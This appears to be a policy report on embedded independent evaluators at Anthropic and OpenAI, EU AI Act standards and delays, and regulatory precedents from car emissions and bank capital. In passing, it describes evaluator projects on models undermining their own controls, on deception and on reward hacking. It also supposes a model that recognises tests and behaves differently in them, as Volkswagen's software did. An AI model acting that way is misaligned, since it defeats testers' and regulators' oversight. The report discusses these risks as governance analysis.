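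On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
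- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions on a few grounds, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun to give METR employee-like access and likened the team to resident bank examiners. A month later, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

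| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | On site, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months (Apollo); a team for six weeks (Transluce) |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to wait |
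| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo can explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work |

The table draws partly on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) for the equipment and workspace, and on Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) for the lack of a veto. The lack of a veto is an advance on METR's lighter review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same month, which Anthropic had the right to veto. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but they have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

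OpenAI's assessors have more limited tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Both projects are useful, but neither would show whether OpenAI's hacking thresholds are sensible.

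Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the company was retreating from that promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pilot may well meet the accord, which sounds easier to satisfy than Altman's promise.

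### What eleven weeks inside Anthropic produced

METR's first long assessment at Anthropic suggests how much evaluators can achieve by working inside a developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

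METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's main combined benchmark, the estimate was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speedup, to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. METR had access to far better data than outsiders normally see, but there was no agreed method for choosing between the analyses.

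Publishing the evidence was harder than getting access to it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR could describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

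Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing but can't check the judgement based on it. A regulator could do some of that checking. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full one to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. Officials could then examine the evidence without competitors seeing it.

### Independence from donors, friends and future access

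The Forum also has a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, and its September letter cites early adoption by evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard makes captured evaluations look independent. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator must disclose partial ownership by a competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator.

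Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A standard could require evaluators to report job offers, and it could set a cooling-off period, a minimum time before someone moves between an evaluator and a developer. Rules on donors are harder to write, because much of the money for testing AI comes from people who became rich in technology, and banning their donations might leave evaluators more dependent on the developers.

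Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, even if nobody threatens or pays it. Neither disclosure nor refusing payment removes that pressure. The European code helps a little by making outside testers compulsory, but a developer that dislikes one evaluator can usually hire another.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers would go further. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, since companies now either test their own models or select the outsiders who do. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Brundage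 and colleagues also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce co-authored Brundage's proposal, and Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter. Evaluators know evaluation better than almost anyone, but they also benefit from rules that require more of it and that define expertise to match their own.

### The January workshop

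The AI Office will take up embedded evaluation at an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, lists questions that closely follow the disputes of the autumn:

- What qualifications do embedded evaluators need beyond those discussed in July, and how can they get credit for confidential work? Should there be public tiers, and could a regulator do the grading?
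- Which internal models, training data, logs and incident records should they see, and should developers warn them about new training methods?
- Should access be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term? If evaluators need to widen the scope halfway through, who settles a dispute about it?
- What may evaluators publish about their findings and about any access they were refused?
- On what grounds may a developer redact or delay a report, for how long, and how should the report mark what is missing?

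The workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods, rotating individual evaluators, and which systemic risks embedded evaluation suits best. Settling the redaction question would probably make the most practical difference. If the AI Office decided that a report must state whether its conclusions depend on missing evidence, every evaluator could expect the right that METR negotiated.

Applicants must submit proposals, which the AI Office will use to choose participants and prepare a discussion document. The Office particularly welcomes people who have carried out embedded evaluations or are about to, and it also wants developers' views. This is sensible, but very few organisations have such experience, and they gained it under contracts with developers. The group that shapes the first draft will therefore be small, much as it was when the code's drafters looked for existing methods of managing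 risk. Publishing the proposals with the applicants' names would let others see where the final criteria came from.

### Forecasts, the Scientific Panel and government institutes

Criteria for evaluators leave open what evaluators should measure. The code requires developers to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers, and these forecasts could lead to better measurement. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is a natural place to make them comparable. At present, one developer's second tier for hacking may match another's third, so two developers who both expect to reach their second tier in "late 2027" could be predicting different abilities.

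Forecasts have an advantage over most safety claims because events can prove them wrong. If developers state date ranges that they expect to be right 80% of the time, about four in five of the actual dates should fall inside those ranges over many forecasts. If only two in five do, the AI Office would know that developers are overconfident about timing, even without a measure of how dangerous any tier is. However, each developer also judges when it has reached a tier, so it could protect a bad forecast by interpreting the tier differently. The number of forecasts will also stay small for some time.

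The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's experts in June 2026. According to the Commission, the panel discussed the scope of its first work at its meeting on 23 November, covering evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These subjects include all four of the code's compulsory risks, and testing methods are a separate line of work. The panel was still defining the work, so it had no method to offer developers. The replies to its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic could show it which measurements companies have.

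Government institutes have made more progress on the routine parts of testing. In July 2026, an international network of them issued its first guidance on good practice. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, improve elicitation step by step and keep results comparable. Comparability depends on details such as the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the guidance complements NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and adds specific recommendations for outside evaluators.

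The network also agreed on how to report results. According to UK AISI, evaluators should describe each test separately, say what they did to bring out the model's abilities, and include estimates of uncertainty. Officials without technical training should be able to understand the main findings. Although the guidance does not set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous, two laboratories that followed it would be less likely to report different success rates just because they counted attempts differently.

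### From code to standard

These documents don't bind developers by themselves, but they can influence EU law through the term "state of the art", since the AI Office can ask a developer why it ignored a method that governments and leading evaluators recommend. Following a method gives a developer the presumption of conformity only if the method is part of a harmonised standard. According to the version of Article 40 on ai-act-law.eu, European standard-setters must take existing international AI standards into account if these fit EU values. So the institutes' work could enter a future European standard if an international body adopted it first.

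| Document | Who writes it | What following it gives a developer | Position for foundation models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on external evaluators | AI Office, after consulting experts | A guide to what the AI Office is likely to accept | Available since October, open to change |
| European code | Independent experts | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption | In use |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Presumption of conformity | No request from the Commission |
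| Common specification | Commission | Presumption of conformity | Not available without a failed request |

The last row covers cases where standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard. As adopted in 2024, Article 41 then lets the Commission write common specifications, technical rules that carry the same presumption as a standard. A developer that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. But the Commission must first have requested a standard, and for foundation models it hasn't. Its separate power to set common rules under Article 56 depends on the AI Office finding the code inadequate, so the Commission can't use either power for now.

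The Commission has been quicker to write rules for its own tests. In spring 2025, it had evaluators review one another's work at a workshop to prepare a binding act on how evaluations must work (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*). The 2026 regulation on officials' access to models appears to be the result. It specifies what officials can demand to see, which is easier to define than what they should conclude from it.

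Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, companies that follow standards "or parts thereof" are presumed to comply, but only with the duties those parts cover. The Commission could therefore request a short standard for developers on how to report tests, keep records and establish an evaluator's independence, and leave danger thresholds for later. A developer that followed it would be presumed to comply with its reporting duties, but the AI Office could still challenge its judgement of the risk.

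### Does legal demand improve the tests?

The code creates paid demand for outside evaluators, and the AI Office's criteria could help serious ones stand out. Developers that must find outside testers have a reason to book and pay them early, and evaluators with steady work can afford to build better tests. Without such demand, the field would depend on donations and whatever access companies chose to give.

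The record so far supports only part of this argument. Eight months after the duties for new models began to apply, the Future of Life Institute described outside evaluators as mostly limited to prompts and answers. Deeper access came after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic cited its own commitment and the White House accord rather than the AI Act. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had acted "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", although the code already required its signatories to use outside testers of some kind. The law seems to have been better at turning a new practice into general criteria than at starting one. Such criteria are still valuable, because a company can end a pilot whenever it likes but would find it harder to fall below a published requirement.

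Writing criteria early can also preserve a method that soon looks inadequate. The code's minimum of 20 business days for most tests dates from July 2025, and just over a year later Apollo argued that outsiders need to be present throughout development. If a harmonised standard had adopted short pre-release tests, a developer could have followed it, gained the presumption of conformity and refused to let anyone look at earlier versions, leaving the Commission to argue against its own standard.

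A market can also favour lenient evaluators. Suppose two evaluators have the same qualifications and no financial ties to developers, but one finds serious problems in three out of ten models and the other in one out of ten. A developer in a hurry will prefer the second, and a score based on qualifications and independence won't reflect the difference. The AI Office could compare evaluators' findings on similar models, or occasionally have a second evaluator repeat a test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people.

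These dangers are smaller if only the criteria least likely to become outdated can become fixed now. Evaluators will need to declare conflicts of interest whatever the models can do, and reports will always need to identify the model tested. Test methods and minimum durations should expire on a set date unless the AI Office renews them based on current evidence. The AI Office has left room for this by calling its views on evaluators provisional, but developers and evaluators signing contracts for next year would need to know which of those views are likely to change.

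## Postponing rules until standards are ready

Under the same Act, the EU has both waited for standards and gone ahead without them. Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The standards were late, so the EU postponed both dates by at least a year. Duties for foundation models had already started in August 2025, although the Commission had not requested standards for them. The amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (the AI Omnibus), left the model duties in place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

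### How the standards fell behind

The Commission requested the high-risk standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The request covered ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking a system against the law). The EU was still negotiating the Act, so the Commission had to revise the request once the text was final.

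In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays", and in April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. Two months later, the European Commission nonetheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, in its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision allowed up to two months for updating the work plan alone. CEN and CENELEC also missed the August deadline.

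The committee explained the delays to EU governments in September 2025, in slides published as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on them. Many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. (The slides give the revised deadline as August 2026, a year later than the Commission's decision does.)

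CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the organisations' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments, and a public consultation would follow as usual. But if the consultation went well, the national bodies would skip their final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

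The emergency plan aimed for the last quarter of 2026. Even if everything had gone well, the first duties would have started before the standards were ready.

By early December 2026, apparently only one standard had legal force. This was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC approved in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, and the European Parliamentary Research Service found that the rest were still in development that month. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. The unfinished standards include those on accuracy and robustness, which depend much more on measurement.

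The remaining standards may arrive too late even for the new dates. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected to open the consultation on EN 18286 within weeks, which means the standard took about a year to go from consultation to publication in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft sent out for consultation in December 2026 would gain legal force around December 2027, when the first postponed duties begin. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

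### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for hiring and similar uses would have begun. In February, Finland had already opposed additions that would push adoption closer to August, because they would make the law less predictable for companies, according to its comments to the Council of the European Union (2026).

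The Commission's proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines in case these were late, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that Parliament preferred set dates for predictability and legal certainty.

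The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), starts the duties on fixed dates even if the standards aren't ready. The dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to a recital, the Commission should ensure that standards, guidance and other help are in place in time. Tying the dates to the standards could have brought the duties forward if the standards had been ready early, but companies would not have known when they had to comply, and the standards committee would have gained some control over when the law applied.

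The postponement will have effects long after 2027, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the company launched the same tool in January 2028, the requirements would apply immediately. The postponement therefore adds 16 months of new products to the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Developers of older foundation models have no such open-ended exemption.

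### The case for waiting

In February 2026, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that companies could not realistically comply yet because the standards would not be ready, guidance was still pending and several countries were still setting up their enforcement authorities. The Commission had missed a deadline that month for guidance on high-risk systems. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reported that European banks also welcomed the delay.

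Legal certainty matters because a company has to build its product around its reading of the law. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool must decide what counts as appropriate accuracy, collect data to show that the tool achieves it, and perhaps repeat the work when a standard defines it differently.

This hurts small firms most, because much of the work costs the same whatever the company's size. If legal advice and testing cost €100,000, a firm with €2 million in revenue spends 5% of it, while a firm with €1 billion spends 0.01%. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the lack of standards, guidance and authorities could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

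Without a standard, some manufacturers also lose the option to assess their own products. Certain EU product laws allow this if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have followed standards, or equivalent rules from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment body, and the EU countries were late in appointing those too. This is probably the best argument for the postponement, because such a company could be unable to sell a safe product on time through no fault of its own.

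Enforcement could also have been uneven. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and without a common standard, one might have accepted a test that another rejected. The AI Omnibus cites this risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" as a reason for having standards and guidance ready in time.

Rushing the standards might also have given bad methods legal force. Under the emergency procedure, a standard can be published with known criticisms left unanswered until the next version. Once the Commission cites that standard, an authority that agrees with the criticisms has to argue against the standard. CEN and CENELEC told Euronews that taking longer would let the standards reflect the state of the art and the consensus of those involved.

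Some critics of the high-risk rules think delaying them is not enough. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay urgent but also wanted the rules reviewed, because makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software were struggling with overlapping requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and that the AI Omnibus gave Brussels more time but changed little of substance. If she is right, finished standards will clarify the Act's requirements but leave them excessive.

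### The case against

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the AI Omnibus from the start. Its *AI Omnibus deal* argues that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards instead of reopening it. Its separate *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the outcome encourages industry lobbying and sets a precedent for reopening other digital laws.

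That precedent could also make companies take the new dates less seriously. A company that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little from it, while a competitor that waited saved the expense. As December 2027 approaches, both have reason to wonder whether the EU will postpone the duties again.

Postponing rules can also reward slow drafting. Many of the people on the committee that writes the standards work for companies, which have less reason to hurry if late standards delay their duties. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to make the committee's work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Nobody has shown that anyone slowed the work deliberately, and the committee's own explanations are plausible.

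The evidence for the argument about pressure is mixed. CEN and CENELEC adopted their emergency measures ten months before the duties were due, citing the urgent demand for standards. But they had already missed two deadlines while the August 2026 date was still in place. Pressure seems to have helped once it was severe, but it didn't produce the standards on time.

The people whom the high-risk rules protect also have to wait. The European Disability Forum told its members in a briefing (EDF 2026) that the changes weaken key human rights protections and give greater priority to companies' interests. For instance, a hiring tool might give low scores to applicants with a speech impairment. Equality and data protection laws still apply, but an applicant who suspects discrimination would have to prove it without the testing and records that the high-risk rules require of the tool's maker.

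The EU also had other ways to deal with late standards. The missed deadlines may have allowed the Commission to write common specifications itself as a fallback. Legislators could also reduce the work for small firms instead of delaying it, and the AI Omnibus does some of this too. For example, it extends simplified documentation to somewhat larger companies and lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system.

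The AI Omnibus also adds a rule that applies without a standard. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant to generate such material but foreseeably could, its provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such material. Providers had about four months to prepare. The legislators evidently thought that some harms were too serious to leave until a standard was ready. This harm is also easier to recognise than most, because an official can look at what the system produces.

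### Why models are a different case

The high-risk rules and the model rules differ in more than the availability of standards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of waiting.

| | High-risk AI systems | Foundation models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Probably thousands, many of them small | About 5 to 15, by the code drafters' estimate |
| Products | From hiring software to medical devices | A few dozen broadly similar models |
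| Supervision | Mostly national authorities | AI Office alone |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment, in some cases by an outside body | Notification and documents, but no approval |
| Standards in December 2026 | One cited, the rest in development | None requested |

Regulators can practically settle details with model developers by talking to them, because there are so few. An official who met one company each working day would need six weeks to meet thirty model developers, but about twenty years to meet 5,000 makers of high-risk systems. A company that makes hiring software can't expect to ask the regulator what "appropriate" means, so it depends much more on a published answer. Model developers also had the European code, and the largest can afford lawyers and test teams to fill the remaining gaps.

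Many high-risk systems are also easier to measure than foundation models. An official can compare a hiring tool's scores with human decisions, or check whether it rejects one group more often than another, although people will disagree about what difference is acceptable. Nobody can measure a foundation model's chance of causing a catastrophe in this way. The EU went ahead with its rules for foundation models and postponed those for high-risk systems, even though useful standards for high-risk systems were closer.

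That choice makes sense when the standard is likely to arrive, because a short wait can save thousands of companies from doing the same work twice. For foundation models, the EU would have been waiting for standards that nobody had started to write, and Bertuzzi's report put their arrival at 2030 at the earliest. In the meantime, the AI Office would have had no power under the model rules to demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

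## Earlier industries regulated before measurement was settled

The EU's decision to regulate foundation models without waiting for standards has precedents. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by 90% before they had a way to do it. In the 1990s American states made factories plan for lower use of toxic chemicals without telling them how much to cut. From the mid-2000s bank supervisors let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. All these rules affected what companies did, but the results were most reliable where outsiders could check them.

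### An exhaust limit before the technology

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 than 1970 models did, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. According to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*, the industry fought the standards, arguing that they were technically impossible to meet. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Act probably the most famous American example of technology-forcing, in which a law sets a standard that no existing technology can meet and leaves firms to develop or license a solution.

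Earnest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, told Congress in 1972 that having to fit catalytic converters to all 1975 models might conceivably stop the company's entire production. His statement is quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, part of an advocacy site that collects industry warnings it considers false alarms.

A catalytic converter turns pollutants in a car's exhaust into less harmful gases. The inventor Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary one by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Carmakers didn't install it, and the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market. The antitrust case ended in a settlement. So the 1970 Act made carmakers finish and install a device that already existed in crude form, which is easier than inventing one.

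The deadlines still slipped. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave carmakers an extra year but set interim limits for 1975, and Congress postponed the full targets in 1974 and again in 1977. New cars did not have to meet the hydrocarbon target until the 1980 model year, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide target. But the interim limits were strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters.

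EPA says its standards "directly sparked" the development of the converter and other controls. The agency is judging its own work, but the order of events supports its claim, since carmakers had left Houdry's device unused for more than a decade. Carmakers also needed others to supply unleaded petrol, because lead ruins a converter. EPA began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s.

The comparison with foundation models is weaker than it first appears because both the safeguards and the measurements for these models are unfinished. In 1970 carmakers didn't know how to clean the exhaust well enough, but laboratories could already measure the pollutants in it by running a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Congress could therefore put a numerical requirement into the law.

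### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Even a precise test can fail if a product can recognise it. In September 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emission controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, reported that nearly half a million diesel vehicles had the software.

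The rules relied partly on the manufacturer's word. Every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, and manufacturers have to certify that their cars meet the standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The official test was also easy to recognise, because a car's wheels turn on the rollers while its steering wheel hardly moves. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

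A foundation model that recognises a test can mislead testers much as Volkswagen's emissions software did, but its behaviour would be harder to investigate. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, and no single line of code would show this.

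The road test has no full equivalent for models either. A researcher could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust within days, without asking the company. But only the developer can see how people use its model, and the most serious failures may occur only once in many millions of conversations.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank capital is a closer parallel, because supervisors had no direct way to measure the risk they wanted to limit. Capital is money from a bank's owners, including retained profits, that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets minimum amounts that depend on how risky the bank's assets are. If a bank has €1 billion of loans with a risk weight of 50%, they count as €500 million, so with a minimum of 8% the bank needs €40 million of capital. At a risk weight of 30%, it would need €24 million.

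Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, large banks could calculate these weights with their own models if their supervisor approved. For each borrower, a bank estimated the probability of default and, under the most advanced approach, the share of the loan it would lose in a default. Banks know their borrowers better than any supervisor does, and a rule that treats safe and risky companies alike gives banks a reason to lend to the risky ones, which pay higher interest rates. But a bank that estimated less risk needed less capital, so it had a reason to underestimate risk.

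The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The borrowers included 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies, though no bank had lent to all of them.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many of the government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss after a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. The Basel formula makes required capital proportional to this estimate, so a bank that expects to lose 45% of a loan after a default needs three times as much capital for it as a bank that expects to lose 15%, if they agree on everything else.

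The Basel Committee then translated the differences into capital ratios, meaning capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. If every bank had reported a ratio of 10%, switching to the median risk weights would have cut one bank's ratio to 7.8% and raised another's to 11.8%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would have changed by less than a percentage point, and the average change would have been 0.8 points. The committee adjusted only the risk weights on loans to governments, banks and companies. The gaps would have been substantially larger if the banks had differed as much on everything else, such as mortgages.

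These results are weak evidence that banks were gaming the rules. Of the ten banks whose ratios would have moved by more than a point, only two would have looked weaker. The other eight had been more cautious than their peers. But the exercise compared banks with the median rather than with the true risk, which the Basel Committee acknowledged was unknown. It would not have revealed an error shared by all 32 banks, such as understating their risks by a fifth. *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*, a Money and Banking blog post about a later version of the exercise, calls it "a dubious assumption at best" that banks weren't using their models to game the system.

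A shortage of defaults probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a bank lends to 100 governments and large companies, and none defaults in ten years. If the bank treats these as 1,000 independent yearly observations, it can rule out yearly default rates above about 0.3%, by the same approximation as for the 300 clean trials of an AI model. But it can't tell a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.2%, which is twenty times higher. Some banks filled such gaps with expert judgement. A separate Basel Committee test of trading positions found that banks' results typically varied more for the more complex ones.

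### The floor under the banks' models

By the peak of the 2008 financial crisis, many people had lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017). The reforms of December 2017 therefore limited how much a bank could gain from using its own model. The new output floor prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the amount given by a standard calculation, which uses risk weights that supervisors set.

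In the earlier example, suppose the standard calculation gives €500 million and the bank's own model gives €300 million. The floor raises the lower figure to €362.5 million, so the bank needs €29 million of capital instead of €24 million. That is still €11 million less than the standard method would require, which gives the bank some reason to keep improving its model.

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that banks have incentives to minimise their risk weights and that nobody can reliably model assets with very few defaults. The reforms stopped banks from using the most advanced approach for large companies and other banks, and ended the use of internal models for operational risk, which includes fraud, failed systems and fines. According to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), banks must also publish the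 results of the standard calculation, so outsiders can see how much a bank benefits from using its own model.

Another limit, the leverage ratio, does not depend on risk estimates. It requires a bank's core capital to be at least 3% of its total exposures. A bank with €1 billion of loans therefore needs €30 million of core capital, even if its model gives a requirement of €10 million.

The Committee did not adopt the output floor until 13 years after Basel II. It planned to phase the floor in from 2022 to 2027, then postponed the start by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2026, American regulators proposed going further by requiring a single method for banks with at least $700 billion in assets and dropping the current approaches that rely on internal models (Orrick, 2026). The proposal would still allow internal models for market risk, without an output floor (Mondaq, *US banking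 agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*).

### Plans for toxic chemicals

Most of the AI Act's duties for the riskiest models are process duties, whereas the car and bank rules mainly were not. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted process duties for toxic chemicals. Their laws required manufacturing plants to review their production and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. A plant might find that it could clean metal parts with a less toxic solvent, or that a leaking valve was wasting chemicals, but the planning duty didn't prescribe either change.

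Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 US plants to test whether state planning laws reduced toxic releases. Plants report their releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory, so Bennear could compare changes in states with and without these laws. In a hypothetical case where releases fell by 40% in states with a planning law and by 30% elsewhere, the law might account for the 10-point difference. Looking only at states with the laws would be less informative, because releases may fall everywhere as technology improves.

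Plants under the planning laws reduced their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source instead of treating the waste afterwards. So the laws affected plants' actual releases as well as their paperwork.

This result is less certain because plants report their own releases, and because a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. Closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures, according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution-prevention plans. For example, a plant that releases 80,000 pounds but reports 50,000 may report more once an inspector starts checking, even if its pollution hasn't increased. A rise in AI incident reports after new rules could similarly reflect better reporting.

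The gains from planning duties may also fade, because a plant's first plan can fix the easy problems, such as a leaking valve or an easily replaced solvent, and leave fewer improvements for later plans. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, note that plans need continual updates to prevent "risk management decay". They favour process duties for AI because its uses are too varied for uniform performance tests, and they cite evidence that planning duties reduced foodborne illness and toxic releases. But they add that good results are "never guaranteed", and this evidence comes from industries where researchers can count the outcome.

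### Whether the same conditions hold for foundation models

Four conditions help to explain why some of these rules worked better than others.

| Condition | Car exhaust | Bank capital | Toxic-chemical plans | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome someone can eventually measure | Yes, from the start | Yes for common losses, hardly for rare ones | Yes, but plants report it themselves | Yes for incidents and some safeguards, no for catastrophic risk |
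| A credible penalty | Yes, though deadlines moved | Yes, supervisors can demand more capital | Weak, since the duty was to plan | Partly, stronger in the EU than in California |
| A regulator able to check the firm's model or test | Not fully, until road tests | Partly, by comparing many banks | Limited | Legal access in the EU, but no settled method |
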